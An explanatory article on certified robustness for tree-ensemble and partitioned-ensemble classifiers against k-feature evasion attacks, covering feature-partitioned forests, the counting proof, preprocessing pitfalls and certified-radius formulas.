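# Certified robustness by construction for voting ensembles: when changing k features cannot change a forest's majority vote

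## What a robustness certificate for a forest promises

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that nobody can change a machine-learning model's prediction on a given input by altering that input within stated limits. Such proofs often take a lot of computation, but a simple design makes them easy to compute for models that decide by voting. Each voter sees only its own share of the input's features, so an attacker who alters k features can affect only a limited number of voters and cannot overturn a large enough majority. Researchers have applied this design to forests of decision trees and to ensembles of neural networks.

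The demand for such proofs comes largely from security. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) gives the example of spammers, who look for small, easy changes to their content that will get it past a filter. The filter's maker wants to know in advance how much such changes can achieve.

### Trees, forests and votes

A decision tree classifies an input by a chain of tests. Each test compares one feature, a measured property of the input, with a fixed threshold. The input goes left if the value is at most the threshold and right otherwise. The chain ends at a leaf, whose class label is the tree's prediction. A forest is a collection of trees that predicts by majority vote. It is one kind of ensemble, which is a combination of several models, and each tree that votes is a member. In *Feature partitioning for robust tree ensembles and their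 certification in adversarial scenarios*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2021) label the two classes −1 and +1 and add up the votes. A positive total means +1, and any other total, including a tie, means −1.

Consider an invented spam filter with four features and three trees:

- Tree 1 votes "spam" if the message has more than 3 links and the sender's account is at most 30 days old.
- Tree 2 votes "spam" if more than 20% of the letters are capitals and the message has more than 5 links.
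- Tree 3 votes "spam" if the message has at most 100 words.

In every other case a tree votes "legitimate". Two messages arrive, one announcing a prize and one containing an invoice.

| Feature | Prize message | Invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Links | 7 | 6 |
| Account age (days) | 2 | 31 |
| Capitals (% of letters) | 40 | 20 |
| Length (words) | 60 | 101 |
| Votes for spam | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The forest is unanimous on both predictions, but how hard they are to change depends on what the attacker is allowed to do.

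### Evasion and the k-feature attack

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by when they happen. In a poisoning attack, the adversary tampers with training, for instance by altering the training data. In an evasion attack, the main concern here, the adversary modifies an input to a trained model so that the model misclassifies it.

An evasion attack needs a limit on what the attacker can change, since an attacker who can rewrite the whole message can get any prediction the forest is able to give. A k-feature attack changes at most k features of an input, each by any amount. The literature also calls it a sparse attack, or an L0 attack, after the L0 distance ‖x − x′‖₀, which counts the positions where the original input x and the altered input x′ differ. With k = 1, the sender of the prize message can delete all seven links. Trees 1 and 2 then switch to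 "legitimate", and a vote of 3 to 0 for spam becomes 2 to 1 against.

Much other work assumes an attacker who may change every feature, but only slightly (an L∞ attack). Suppose each feature in the spam filter may change by up to one unit. The prize message is safe, because none of its values lies within one unit of a threshold that matters. The invoice is not safe, because all three trees switch to "spam" if its account age falls to 30 days, its capitals rise to 21% and its length falls to 100 words. Yet no change to a single feature of the invoice, however large, can overturn its vote. So neither kind of attacker is always stronger, and a guarantee against small changes to every feature does not cover large changes to a few.

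A defence against small changes to every feature can fail badly against an attacker who can change one feature without limit. Calzavara and colleagues tested a tree-training method that earlier researchers had used against small changes to every feature. On a breast-cancer dataset, an attacker changing one feature at will reduced its accuracy to 0.562, compared with 0.877 for an ordinary random forest with no defence. They explain that such an attacker can always cross the threshold, whichever one the training algorithm picks, so the algorithm has no basis for preferring one threshold to another.

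Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, recommend counting altered features for tabular data, where features differ in type and scale. In the spam filter, for example, there is no good reason to treat one day, one link and one percentage point as changes of equal size. Hammoudeh and Lowd also describe a network in which a different sensor measures each feature. An attacker who takes over one sensor can report any value from it but can't affect the others, so the attack alters at most one feature.

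Other attacks fit this guarantee less well. NIST reports a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which attackers had evaded the image classifier by cropping, masking or blurring. Blurring alters many pixels, so a guarantee for small k would not cover it.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

When an attack on a model fails, the tester knows only that this particular search found no change that alters the prediction. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) defines r\* as the size of the smallest such change. Any successful attack gives an upper bound on r\*, but a guarantee needs a lower bound, which attacks can't provide.

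The smallest change an attack finds can be much larger than the true minimum. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) measured this gap in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, using a boosted ensemble (one whose trees add up numerical scores instead of counting votes) with 200 trees for each of the ten handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. An exact solver found the true minimum in 375 seconds per image. SignOPT, a general-purpose attack that sees only the model's output labels, found changes 13.93 times as large, so a tester who relied on it alone would have overestimated the safe distance by that factor. Two other existing attacks found changes 8.36 and 4 times as large, and the paper's own attack, written specifically for trees, found changes 2.07 times as large. These figures concern small changes spread over all pixels, so the factors may not hold for k-feature attacks, but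 a failed k-feature attack likewise doesn't prove that no successful change exists.

Testing defences against attacks has also repeatedly misled researchers. NIST describes a history of defences that looked sound against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. Tramèr and colleagues designed a new attack for each defence they examined and circumvented 13 of them.

A certificate replaces the search with a proof that no attack in a stated class changes a given model's prediction on a given input. For the invoice and k = 1, the proof is short. Account age, capitals and length each appear in one tree, so changing any one of them can flip at most one vote, which leaves at least a 2 to 1 majority for "legitimate". The number of links appears in two trees, but raising it changes no test result, and if it is lowered, both trees still vote "legitimate". These cases cover every possible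 value of every feature.

This kind of case analysis becomes impractical in a forest of hundreds of trees (Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the exact problem is NP-complete), so practical methods are cruder. One crude method only counts the trees that use each feature. It cannot certify the invoice, because links occur in two trees and two changed votes would be enough to overturn the result, even though the invoice is in fact safe against any one-feature attack. A missing certificate is therefore weak evidence of danger, whereas a valid certificate proves that no attack in its class can change the forest's vote.

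### Unchanged is not the same as correct

A certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same. *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021) calls a classifier stable on an input if no permitted attack changes its prediction, and robust on it if the prediction is also correct. In the paper's example, a classifier that gives the same answer to everything is stable on all inputs but useless. If the invoice above is really a fraud, the forest lets it through even though its certificate is valid.

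"Robust" also gets applied to things of different scope, and arguments about certified forests go wrong when a claim about one becomes a claim about another. The widest in scope is a property of the forest itself. Calzavara and colleagues, in their paper on feature partitioning, define a robust forest T for a budget of b features by the condition

for every input x, and every x′ with ‖x − x′‖₀ ≤ b: more than |T|/2 of the trees t satisfy t(x) = t(x′).

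This definition does not depend on test data, so it applies to inputs that nobody has seen yet. However, it describes individual trees and does not determine the forest's prediction, because the trees that keep their votes may disagree with each other.

A certificate concerns the forest's prediction on one input. Hammoudeh and Lowd call such a guarantee pointwise. It usually comes with a certified radius, the largest number of altered features for which the certificate holds at that input. For the invoice, the full case analysis gives a radius of 1, because altering account age and capitals together produces two votes for spam. An operator can compute the radius for each message as it arrives, without knowing the message's true class.

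Finally, a score is an average over a labelled test set, so it depends on which examples the set happens to contain. *Beyond Robustness* illustrates this with a two-feature example in which the same tree scores 0.7 on one test set and 0.4 on another very close to it, because more points in the second set lie near the tree's thresholds. The paper proposes a stricter measure, resilience, which also requires stable predictions in a neighbourhood around each test input. Under this measure, the tree scores 0.4 on both test sets.

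### Two scores, on ten messages

Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly no matter what the permitted attacker does. Certified accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly and that also have a certificate at the given budget.

| Messages | Prediction without attack | Can some one-feature change flip it? | Certificate found? |
|---|---|---|---|
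| 1 to 5 | correct | no | yes |
| 6 and 7 | correct | no | no |
| 8 and 9 | correct | yes | no |
| 10 | wrong | no | yes |

Ordinary accuracy is 9/10. An attacker can change the forest's answers on messages 8 and 9 from right to wrong, so accuracy under attack is 7/10. Certified accuracy is 5/10 because the proof method is too crude to show that messages 6 and 7 are safe, like the invoice. Message 10 has a certificate, but it doesn't count because the forest's answer is wrong. A better proof method could raise certified accuracy to 7/10 but no higher, since no valid proof exists for messages 8 and 9. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy under attack.

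An attack search errs in the opposite direction. If it breaks message 8 but misses message 9, the tester reports 8/10, which is too high. Together, the two figures show that the true value lies between 5/10 and 8/10.

In practice, the gap depends on the budget. Calzavara and colleagues computed both scores exactly for forests of about 300 trees on the breast-cancer data. For a forest with design budget b = 1, built to withstand one altered feature, accuracy under a one-feature attack was 0.912 and certified accuracy was 0.886. The test set held a fifth of 569 records, so the difference is about three patients. Against two altered features, the same forest still had an accuracy under attack of 0.763, but its certified accuracy was 0, because the proof method counts the trees that altered features might reach and cannot certify any prediction once k exceeds b. For a forest with b = 4, the two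 scores were identical at one, two and three altered features (0.904, 0.868 and 0.798). The dataset is small and the scores may not agree as closely on other data, but these results show that the lower bound need not be pessimistic.

### What "by construction" covers

Developers often harden a model through adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data. They find out only afterwards whether it worked, and later attacks may not resemble the ones used in training. A guarantee by construction follows from how the developer built the model and requires no search for attacks.

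In the spam filter above, one altered feature can reach two trees, because both test the number of links. If the developer instead gives each tree its own features, with none shared, k altered features can reach at most k trees. A tree is a reachable member if it uses at least one altered feature, because its vote may then change. The bound of k reachable members holds for every message, whatever thresholds the trees learned, so the developer knows it before any message arrives.

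According to a theorem in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), stated for committees of models in general, a majority vote cannot change if more than half of the members keep one common verdict under every permitted attack. Separate features ensure that most members keep their verdicts, but whether those verdicts agree depends on the message. The only way to find out is to run the trees and compute the vote margin, which is the votes for the winning class minus the votes for the runner-up.

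Calzavara and colleagues, who invented the partitioned forest, describe their models as robust by construction in the journal version of their work. In the 2020 preprint, *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues more carefully call them "in most of the cases, robust by construction", and tie the claim to inputs that most of the trees classify correctly. The preprint's wording better describes what a user gets, because changing a single feature may overturn a 2 to 1 vote on a message, however carefully the developer divided the features.

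Reading off the margin takes very little computation. Hammoudeh and Lowd run each member once on the input and compute the certified radius from the vote counts, without searching for an attack. Their ensembles generally have fewer than 200 members. The user gets the radius along with the prediction.

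## Giving each tree its own features

In the invented spam filter, changing one feature could affect two of the three trees, because both tested the number of links. Calzavara and colleagues limit such overlap with a training method they call the Feature Partitioned Forest. Before training any tree, the method assigns the features each tree may use, and this assignment alone bounds the number of trees an attacker can affect.

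### How the algorithm builds the forest

The developer chooses a design budget b, which is the number of altered features the forest should withstand, and a number of rounds r. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. It splits all the features at random into 2b+1 blocks of equal size, or as near to equal as the numbers allow. Every feature goes into exactly one block.
2. For each block, it removes all other columns from the training data and trains one decision tree on what remains. Calzavara and colleagues call the reduced dataset a projection.
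3. It measures how accurately the 2b+1 new trees, voting together, classify the training data. If they beat the score for always guessing the most common class, they join the forest. Otherwise the algorithm discards them and draws a new split.

After r rounds the forest has r(2b+1) trees. Suppose the spam filter also recorded the numbers of attachments and recipients, which makes six features, and the developer chose b = 1 and r = 2. The algorithm might then produce these blocks:

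| | Tree A | Tree B | Tree C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | links, attachments | account age, capitals | length, recipients |
| Round 2 | links, length | account age, attachments | capitals, recipients |

A sender who changes the number of links can affect only Tree A in each round, so the change reaches two of the six trees.

The developer runs several rounds because any single split may be poor. Some features, such as links and account age in the original filter, are informative only in combination, and a tree can't combine features from different blocks. Calzavara and colleagues allowed up to 300 trees in their experiments, so with b = 4 they ran 33 rounds of nine trees. A random split of the 30 features in the breast-cancer data puts a given pair in the same block about 8% of the time, or in two or three of the 33 rounds on average.

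The acceptance test in step 3 is easy to pass. It scores a round's trees together, so a tree whose block contains no useful features can stay if the other trees make up for it. In the wine data, which Calzavara and colleagues also used, 73% of the records belong to one class, so a round only has to classify slightly more than 73% of the training records correctly. The proof doesn't depend on the test, because every split the algorithm could draw satisfies the counting bound.

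A larger b spreads the informative features over more trees. Calzavara and colleagues point out that every learning method faces a version of this problem, since an attacker who can change any b features can change all the informative ones unless there are more than b of them. A partitioned forest needs at least 2b+1 informative features to give each tree one. For each dataset, Calzavara and colleagues counted the features that account for 90% of the total importance in an ordinary random forest. The last column below is calculated from those counts.

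| Dataset | Features | Features with 90% of the importance | Largest b that allows one of them per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 15 | 7 |
| Spam | 57 | 26 | 12 |
| Handwritten digits, 0 or 1 | 784 | 54 | 26 |
| Handwritten digits, 5 or 6 | 784 | 173 | 86 |

The wine experiments went up to b = 5. At that setting, the 13 features are split into 11 blocks, so at least four trees in every round have none of the seven important features.

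### The counting proof

Let B be the set of features that the attacker alters, with |B| ≤ b, and let 𝒫 be the set of blocks in one round. Calzavara and colleagues call 𝒫 robust if fewer than half of its blocks contain an altered feature, whichever features the attacker picks:

for every B with |B| ≤ b: the number of blocks P in 𝒫 with B ∩ P ≠ ∅ is less than |𝒫|/2.

A split into 2b+1 disjoint blocks always meets this condition. Each altered feature lies in exactly one block, so b altered features lie in at most b blocks. At least b+1 blocks therefore contain no altered feature, and b+1 is more than half of 2b+1. This is the smallest number of blocks that works, because with 2b blocks the attacker could alter one feature in each of b blocks, which is exactly half.

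A tree trained on one block tests only features in that block. If none of those features changes, every test gives the same result, so the input reaches the same leaf and the tree's vote stays the same. Changing b features can therefore change the votes of at most b trees in a round.

Each round splits the features anew, so trees from different rounds may share features. But a feature lies in only one block per round, so at most r trees in the whole forest use it, as Calzavara and colleagues note in the preprint. Altering b features therefore affects at most rb of the r(2b+1) trees and leaves at least r(b+1) unaffected. With b = 4 and 33 rounds, the attacker can affect at most 132 of the 297 trees, and at least 165 keep their votes.

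These proportions depend on b but not on the number of rounds. An attacker with the full budget can reach b/(2b+1) of the trees, which is 33% for b = 1, 44% for b = 4 and 49% for b = 20. A forest built for a large budget therefore has only a slim majority of trees that the attacker can't reach.

Because of the bound, every forest built this way is robust in the sense of Calzavara and colleagues, meaning that more than half of its trees keep their votes under any attack within the budget, whether or not those trees agree with each other.

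Calzavara and colleagues propose two ways of combining the votes. In the flat version, all r(2b+1) trees vote together. In the hierarchical version, a majority vote among the trees of each round gives one answer, and a second vote combines the r answers. The forest is robust in this sense either way, because the property concerns only the individual trees.

The bound of b trees per round is a worst case, but an attacker can come close to it without knowing the blocks. In an appendix, Calzavara and colleagues analyze an attacker who picks features at random. With b = 5 and about 100 features, five random picks fall in at least four of the eleven blocks about 85% of the time.

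The proof requires only that the blocks be disjoint and that each member give the same output for the same input, so the split need not be random and the members need not be trees. Hammoudeh and Lowd use this freedom in feature partition aggregation, their version of the design. They split the features only once, so each altered feature affects at most one member. For images, they prefer a regular pattern that gives each of T members every T-th pixel. Choosing the blocks by hand can also fix several cases where the proof's assumptions fail.

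### The random subspace method

The random subspace method of Ho (1998) trains each member of an ensemble on a random subset of the features to reduce the model's variance. Calzavara and colleagues name it as the closest ancestor of their algorithm. Biggio and colleagues (2010) used the method to build ensembles that resist attacks. An ordinary random forest also samples features, but it draws a new sample for every test within a tree, so a single tree may use any feature.

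The random subspace method does not limit how many ensemble members can use the same feature. Calzavara and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, one feature could appear in every subset, so an attacker who altered it could affect every member.

Such an extreme draw is very unlikely with hundreds of trees. In the experiments of Calzavara and colleagues, the method worked best when each tree received 20% of the features, which is six of the 30 in the breast-cancer data. At that setting, an attacker reaches 20% of the trees on average by altering one feature, 37% by altering two and 50% by altering three. In a partitioned forest with b = 3, altering three features reaches at most 43% of the trees, whichever three the attacker chooses.

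So the typical difference is modest, though it may matter once the average reaches half of the trees. On this dataset, the random subspace forest's accuracy fell from 0.833 under attacks on two features to 0.658 under attacks on three. More importantly, the partitioned forest's ceiling covers every choice of features and is known before training. For a random subspace forest, somebody has to examine the subsets after they are drawn to work out which features an attacker would pick.

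### Preprocessing that connects the trees

The proof assumes that altering one feature changes the input of only one tree per round. Calzavara and colleagues start from a vector of numbers for each record and don't discuss how a developer produced them. Developers often transform raw data before training, and some transformations let a single altered field change the input of every tree. This is deduced from the definition of the projection, not found by experiment.

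A spam filter might count three suspicious words and give each count to a different tree. Suppose a message contains the words 10, 30 and 60 times. If the developer first divides each count by their total, a step called row normalisation, the trees receive 10%, 30% and 60%. If a spammer then adds the first word another 100 times, the total rises to 200 and the trees receive 55%, 15% and 30%. Changing one count has changed the input to all three trees, so the proof no longer guarantees that any of their votes will stay the same.

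To fix this, the developer can split the features first, then normalise each block using only its own columns. Alternatively, the developer can scale each column by a constant, such as its average in the training data. This is safe against evasion because the constant is fixed before the attacker acts.

Principal component analysis causes the same problem. It replaces the original columns with weighted sums, each of which usually includes every column. If the developer computes these sums first and then distributes them among the trees, altering one original column changes nearly all the sums, and so the input of nearly every tree. The robust-forest property still holds for an attacker who alters b of the sums, but real attackers alter the original columns. The developer can again fix this by splitting the original columns into blocks first and computing components separately within each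 block, but this loses any component that combines columns from different blocks.

When an input has missing values, filling them in, known as imputation, can make a tree depend on features outside its own block. Suppose a message arrives without its account age, and the system estimates it from the number of links, a feature in another block. For that message, the tree that uses account age also depends on the number of links. If every block has a missing value that the system estimates from links, changing that one feature can affect every tree. The system can prevent this by filling each gap with the median of the same column in the training data, or by estimating the value only from columns in the same block.

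The order of such steps mattered in Hammoudeh and Lowd's image experiments. Each of their networks receives a full-size image with every pixel outside its block set to zero. During training, they randomly crop, flip and partly erase images only after inserting the zeros, so that no network receives information from additional pixels. In the opposite order, a crop could shift a pixel from another block into a position that the network uses. The networks do share training labels, and Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that one false label could, in the worst case, change every network's vote. An evasion attacker can't exploit this, because the labels aren't used after training.

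The same check covers all these cases. For each tree, the developer lists every raw field that can influence the tree's input at prediction time. Within a round, no field may appear on two lists. The developer can find some leaks quickly by altering one field in some test messages and recording which trees receive different inputs. Proving that there are no leaks requires tracing the computation, because this test can miss some. For instance, a leak through imputation doesn't show up until a value is missing.

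### What counts as one feature

Even without a leak between columns, the count can be wrong if the attacker changes something other than individual columns. Categorical fields are a common example. Many models need numbers, so developers often use one-hot encoding, which turns a field such as "attachment type" into one column per category, with a 1 in the column of the actual category and 0 in the others. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) notes that this increases the number of features.

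Changing the category alters two of these columns. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) gives the example of changing [0,1,0] to [1,0,0]. The testing tool in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats a valid change of category as a difference in exactly two positions.

A partitioned forest with three blocks is built to withstand one altered feature (b = 1). If the three columns for attachment type land in three different blocks, a spammer who replaces a PDF with an archive file changes only one field, but the change reaches two of the three trees. The forest then no longer has the majority of untouched trees that the counting proof requires.

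The developer can fix this by splitting the original fields into blocks before encoding them, so that all columns of a field go to the same tree. A changed category can then affect only one tree per round, and 2b+1 blocks are enough. Alternatively, the developer can leave the columns scattered and count each changed category as two altered columns. An attacker who changes b categories then alters up to 2b columns, so the forest needs 4b+1 blocks. For b = 4, that means 17 blocks instead of nine, and each tree gets about half as many columns.

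Keeping the columns together also helps if an attacker can bypass the encoder and write to the encoded columns. Such an attacker could produce one of the invalid encodings that Silva and colleagues list, such as several active categories in one field, and alter all of the field's columns at once. Counting two columns per field would then underestimate the attack, but if the columns share a block, the attack still reaches only one tree per round.

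A developer could also number the categories and store them in a single column, which needs no repair. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* prefers one-hot encoding because numbering imposes an order that the categories don't have. This matters less for a decision tree, since two threshold tests can single out any one number, though the extra tests make the tree deeper.

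The choice of unit also affects how to read published budgets. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a comparison of attacks on tabular data, found that one-hot encoding significantly affects the attacks' sparsity (how few features they change). A certificate for k columns is therefore a different guarantee from a certificate for k fields. Hammoudeh and Lowd use the larger unit for colour images, counting each pixel as one feature although it consists of three numbers for red, green and blue. A photograph in the CIFAR10 dataset therefore has 1,024 features rather than 3,072, and a certificate for ten pixels covers up to 30 altered numbers.

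It also follows from the definitions that ratios and other derived columns need similar care. Suppose the spam filter stores links, length and links per word, and each goes to a different tree. Changing the number of links also changes the ratio, so it changes the inputs of two trees. The developer can put the ratio in the same block as the two fields it depends on, or the algorithm can compute the ratio only in rounds where those fields share a block.

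Grouping stops working when many ratios share an input. If the filter also stores capitals per word and attachments per word, all of these columns depend on length and must go into one block, which leaves few features for the other trees. In that case it is better to drop the ratios and give the trees the raw counts.

Some connections between features don't show up in the preprocessing. The original spam filter records capitals as a percentage of letters and length as a number of words. A spammer who appends a long lower-case passage changes both features with one action. The certificate remains valid, but this action counts as two feature changes. If one action can change columns in at most c blocks, a forest needs 2bc+1 blocks to withstand b actions.

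### Which attackers a feature count describes

Counting changed features suits an attacker who fully controls a few sources of data and can't change the rest. The compromised sensor that Hammoudeh and Lowd describe fits this case if each sensor supplies one column. If a sensor supplies both the current temperature and the average over the last hour, an attacker who controls it controls two columns, and both should go in the same block. Hammoudeh and Lowd also mention datasets whose columns come from several parties. For these datasets, the party is the natural unit, and the developer should put each party's columns in the same block.

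Even an attacker who can change only one feature can be worth defending against. Calzavara and colleagues cite an experiment by Su and colleagues in which changing a single pixel per image reduced a deep image network's accuracy to 16%.

The count doesn't help against an attacker who changes every feature slightly, because every tree's block then contains an altered feature, however small the change. Increasing b doesn't help either. Each of the 2b+1 blocks needs at least one feature, so b is always less than half the number of features.

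Protection against small changes has to come from the individual trees. Calzavara and colleagues note that a developer can combine their partition with any method for training the trees, including methods that harden them against attacks, although such training does not by itself prove robustness. If a separate proof shows that, for a given input, certain trees keep their votes under small changes to all their features, then an attacker who rewrites b features and slightly changes all the others can change the votes of at most rb of those trees, plus any trees that lack such a proof.

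An attacker may also be unable to change some features. If the e-mail provider records the account age and the sender can't falsify it, the set B of altered features never contains it. The proof then still holds if every tree uses account age, and the developer needs to split only the remaining features into 2b+1 blocks. Each tree gets more information, and the bound on reachable trees stays the same. But the guarantee then depends on senders being unable to change their account age, and a spammer who buys an old account would reach every tree with that one change.

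## When the majority vote is provably unchanged

Splitting the features into 2b+1 blocks guarantees that most trees keep their votes, but the forest's majority vote can still change. Suppose three trees, built for b = 1, vote +1, +1 and −1 on a message, so the majority vote is +1. An attacker alters one feature that only the first tree uses, and that tree switches to −1. The other two trees keep their votes, as the counting proof guarantees, but the majority vote is now −1. Those two trees disagreed with each other, so the first tree's vote decided the result.

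### Unaffected trees and an unaffected vote

In the preprint, Calzavara and colleagues write that if most trees classify an input correctly, "the attacker has no chance to attack the whole ensemble". The example shows that this is false, because if the correct answer is +1, two of the three trees are right and altering one feature still changes the result. Later they note more carefully that their definition of a robust forest does not guarantee the forest's accuracy.

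An unaffected majority of trees also doesn't imply the journal version's claim that the design limits how much accuracy an attacker can take away. Suppose each of three trees is wrong on a different third of the inputs. Every input then gets two correct votes and one wrong one, so the forest is always right. But an attacker who can flip one correct vote on each input reduces the accuracy from 100% to 0%.

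The effect was milder on the breast-cancer data. With b = 1 and a single round, which makes exactly three trees, Calzavara and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.956 without attack and 0.842 when the attacker could alter one feature. On a test set of about 114 patients, the attacker could overturn about 13 correct predictions, although the attack never changed more than one tree's vote.

The missing premise is that the unaffected members must themselves form a majority for one class. The theorem in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* includes this premise by requiring more than half of the models to keep one common verdict.

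This theorem requires one fixed group of models that withstands every attack. A partitioned forest may have no such group, because even an attacker who can change only one feature can choose which tree to affect. We can instead apply the theorem separately to each set B of features that the attacker might alter. Every tree that uses no feature in B keeps its vote. If, for every possible B of at most k features, these unchanged trees include a majority of the forest voting for the same class, no k-feature attack can change the forest's answer. For example, three trees that all vote +1 pass this test for k = 1, since the two trees that the attacker doesn't reach outvote the third.

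### How large a margin is enough

Checking every set B would take far too long in a large forest, but the vote margin makes it unnecessary. Let W be the number of votes for the winning class and R the number for the runner-up, and suppose an attack can reach at most a members. The most damage a reachable member can do is to switch from the winner to the runner-up. This lowers W by one and raises R by one, so the margin shrinks by two. A member that votes for some third class can close the gap by only one, and a member that already votes for the runner-up can't close it at all. After the attack, the margin is therefore at least W − R − 2a, and the result cannot change if

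W − R > 2a.

In the opening example, a is 1 and the margin is 1, which is too small. A unanimous vote of three trees has a margin of 3, which is enough.

For two classes and an odd number of members, this condition is equivalent to the theorem's majority requirement, applied to every set of reachable members of size a. With more classes, the margin condition can certify votes that the theorem can't. Suppose eleven members vote 6 for "legitimate", 3 for "spam" and 2 for "fraud", and an attack can reach one of them. Only five are certain to keep voting "legitimate", which is not a majority, so the theorem doesn't apply. But the margin is 3, and changing one vote can reduce it by at most 2, so "legitimate" still wins.

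The difference matters in ensembles with many classes. Hammoudeh and Lowd used 180 networks in one experiment on CIFAR10, which has ten image classes. The margin condition covers 24 altered pixels if the winning class leads by at least 49 votes. A class with 80 of the 180 votes has that lead if no other class has more than 31, even though most of the networks voted for other classes.

### The certified radius

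When the blocks are disjoint and there is only one round, each altered feature reaches at most one member, so a = k. The certified radius is then

⌊(W − R − t)/2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The term t is 1 if a tie between the two classes goes to the runner-up and 0 if it goes to the winner.

The formula follows from the worst case above. After k votes have switched, the winner has W − k votes and the runner-up has R + k. If ties go to the winner, it stays ahead when W − k ≥ R + k. If ties go to the runner-up, the winner needs one more vote, so W − k ≥ R + k + 1. Both conditions can be written as W − R − 2k ≥ t, where t is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The radius is the largest whole number k that satisfies this inequality.

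*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proved the same formula for ensembles whose members each train on a separate share of the training records. Hammoudeh and Lowd extended it to features. Both papers break ties in favor of the lower-numbered class, an arbitrary rule that must stay fixed. The table applies the formula to eleven members with disjoint blocks.

| Votes for legitimate, spam, fraud | Margin | Radius if ties go to the runner-up | Radius if ties go to the winner |
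|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 0, 0 | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| 9, 1, 1 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 6, 3, 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 6, 4, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The tie rule matters only when the margin is even. With votes of 6, 4 and 1, switching one vote from the first class to the second produces a tie at 5, and the rule determines whether the prediction changes. With two classes and an odd number of trees, the margin is always odd, so developers can ignore t. But a partitioned forest with an even number of rounds has an even number of trees. Calzavara and colleagues resolve ties as −1, so in that case t is 1 for a prediction of +1 and 0 for −1.

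With several classes, the developer only needs to do the calculation for the runner-up, as long as the same bound on reachable members applies to every rival. A class with fewer votes than the runner-up is at least one vote further behind, and a favourable tie rule is worth only one vote, so that class can never be an easier target. If several classes share second place, the developer should use one that would win a tie against the winner, if there is one.

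Calzavara and colleagues sketch a version for several classes that checks each rival separately. To make class c win, the attacker must change at least half as many votes as the correct class's lead over c, rounded up. Separate checks are useful because their method depends on which trees the attacker can reach, and these may vary by rival. The sketch counts every tie as a success for the attacker, so it corresponds to t = 1 throughout.

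Hammoudeh and Lowd call the radius tight against a worst-case adversary, who can turn a member's vote into any class by altering one feature. This adversary needs to alter exactly one more feature than the radius to change the result. So a method that uses only the votes and the disjoint blocks cannot certify a larger radius, because an ensemble with the same votes and blocks may be that fragile.

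A particular ensemble may be more robust than its radius guarantees, since flipping one of its trees may take two altered features or be impossible. Calzavara and colleagues tested one-round forests on the breast-cancer data. With five trees, the radius can't exceed 2, yet about 12% of the predictions remained correct under every attack on three features. With three trees, the radius can't exceed 1, and altering two features did reduce accuracy to exactly 0. Proving any extra robustness requires looking inside the trees, or holding a run-off between the top two classes in which members that voted for other classes also count.

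### How many trees may be wrong

When a forest classifies an input correctly, the margin condition limits how many of its trees can be wrong. With two classes and one round of 2b+1 trees, of which w are wrong, the margin is 2b+1 − 2w, which exceeds 2k only if w ≤ b − k. If the attacker uses the full design budget, k = b, no tree can be wrong. For example, a forest with nine trees and b = 4 withstands four altered features only on inputs where all nine trees agree.

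When the trees from all r rounds vote together, each altered feature can affect one tree per round, so a = rk and the certified radius is ⌊(W − R − t)/(2r)⌋. Suppose a forest with b = 4 and 33 rounds has 297 trees, which vote 250 to 47. Dividing the margin of 203 by 66 and rounding down gives a radius of 3.

The forest can then tolerate w wrong trees as long as r(2b+1) − 2w > 2rk. Dividing by the number of trees gives the share that may be wrong:

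w / (r(2b+1)) < (2b+1 − 2k) / (2(2b+1)).

The right-hand side equals one half minus k/(2b+1) and does not depend on the number of rounds. It is half of the trees minus the share that the attacker can reach. At k = b the condition becomes w < r/2, as Calzavara and colleagues state in the journal version. For the forest with 297 trees and an attacker who alters four features, the condition holds if at most 16 trees are wrong.

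| Design budget b | Trees per round | Limit for k = 1 | Limit for k = 2 | Limit for k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 17% | none | none |
| 2 | 5 | 30% | 10% | none |
| 3 | 7 | 36% | 21% | 7% |
| 4 | 9 | 39% | 28% | 17% |
| 5 | 11 | 41% | 32% | 23% |

The share of wrong trees must stay below the limit, and "none" means that this count can't certify even a unanimous vote. Each column shows that it helps to build the forest for more altered features than the attacker is likely to manage. If someone expects two altered features, choosing b = 2 requires more than 90% of the trees to be right, while with b = 5 just over 68% is enough.

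In the experiments, too, the best b was always larger than k on the wine, breast-cancer and spam datasets. Calzavara and colleagues chose b from 1 to 5 by measuring accuracy under attack on separate validation data. On the breast-cancer data, for example, they chose b = 3, 4 and 5 for attackers who alter one, two and three features, respectively.

### Why real trees gain less

Judging by the table, increasing b would bring a very large benefit if the trees stayed equally accurate. Suppose each tree is wrong on 18% of inputs, independently of the others, and the attacker alters two features. With one round and b = 2, certified accuracy would be 0.82⁵, or 37%, because all five trees must be right. With b = 5, it would be 88%, because up to three of the eleven trees may be wrong.

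Under the same assumptions, the majority's ordinary accuracy rises only from 96% with five trees to 99% with eleven. Condorcet's jury theorem describes this effect: if voters err independently and each is right more than half of the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* uses the theorem to explain the accuracy of committees and adds that it does not by itself establish robustness. For example, on most of the inputs that the five-tree majority classifies correctly, at least one tree is wrong and the certificate fails.

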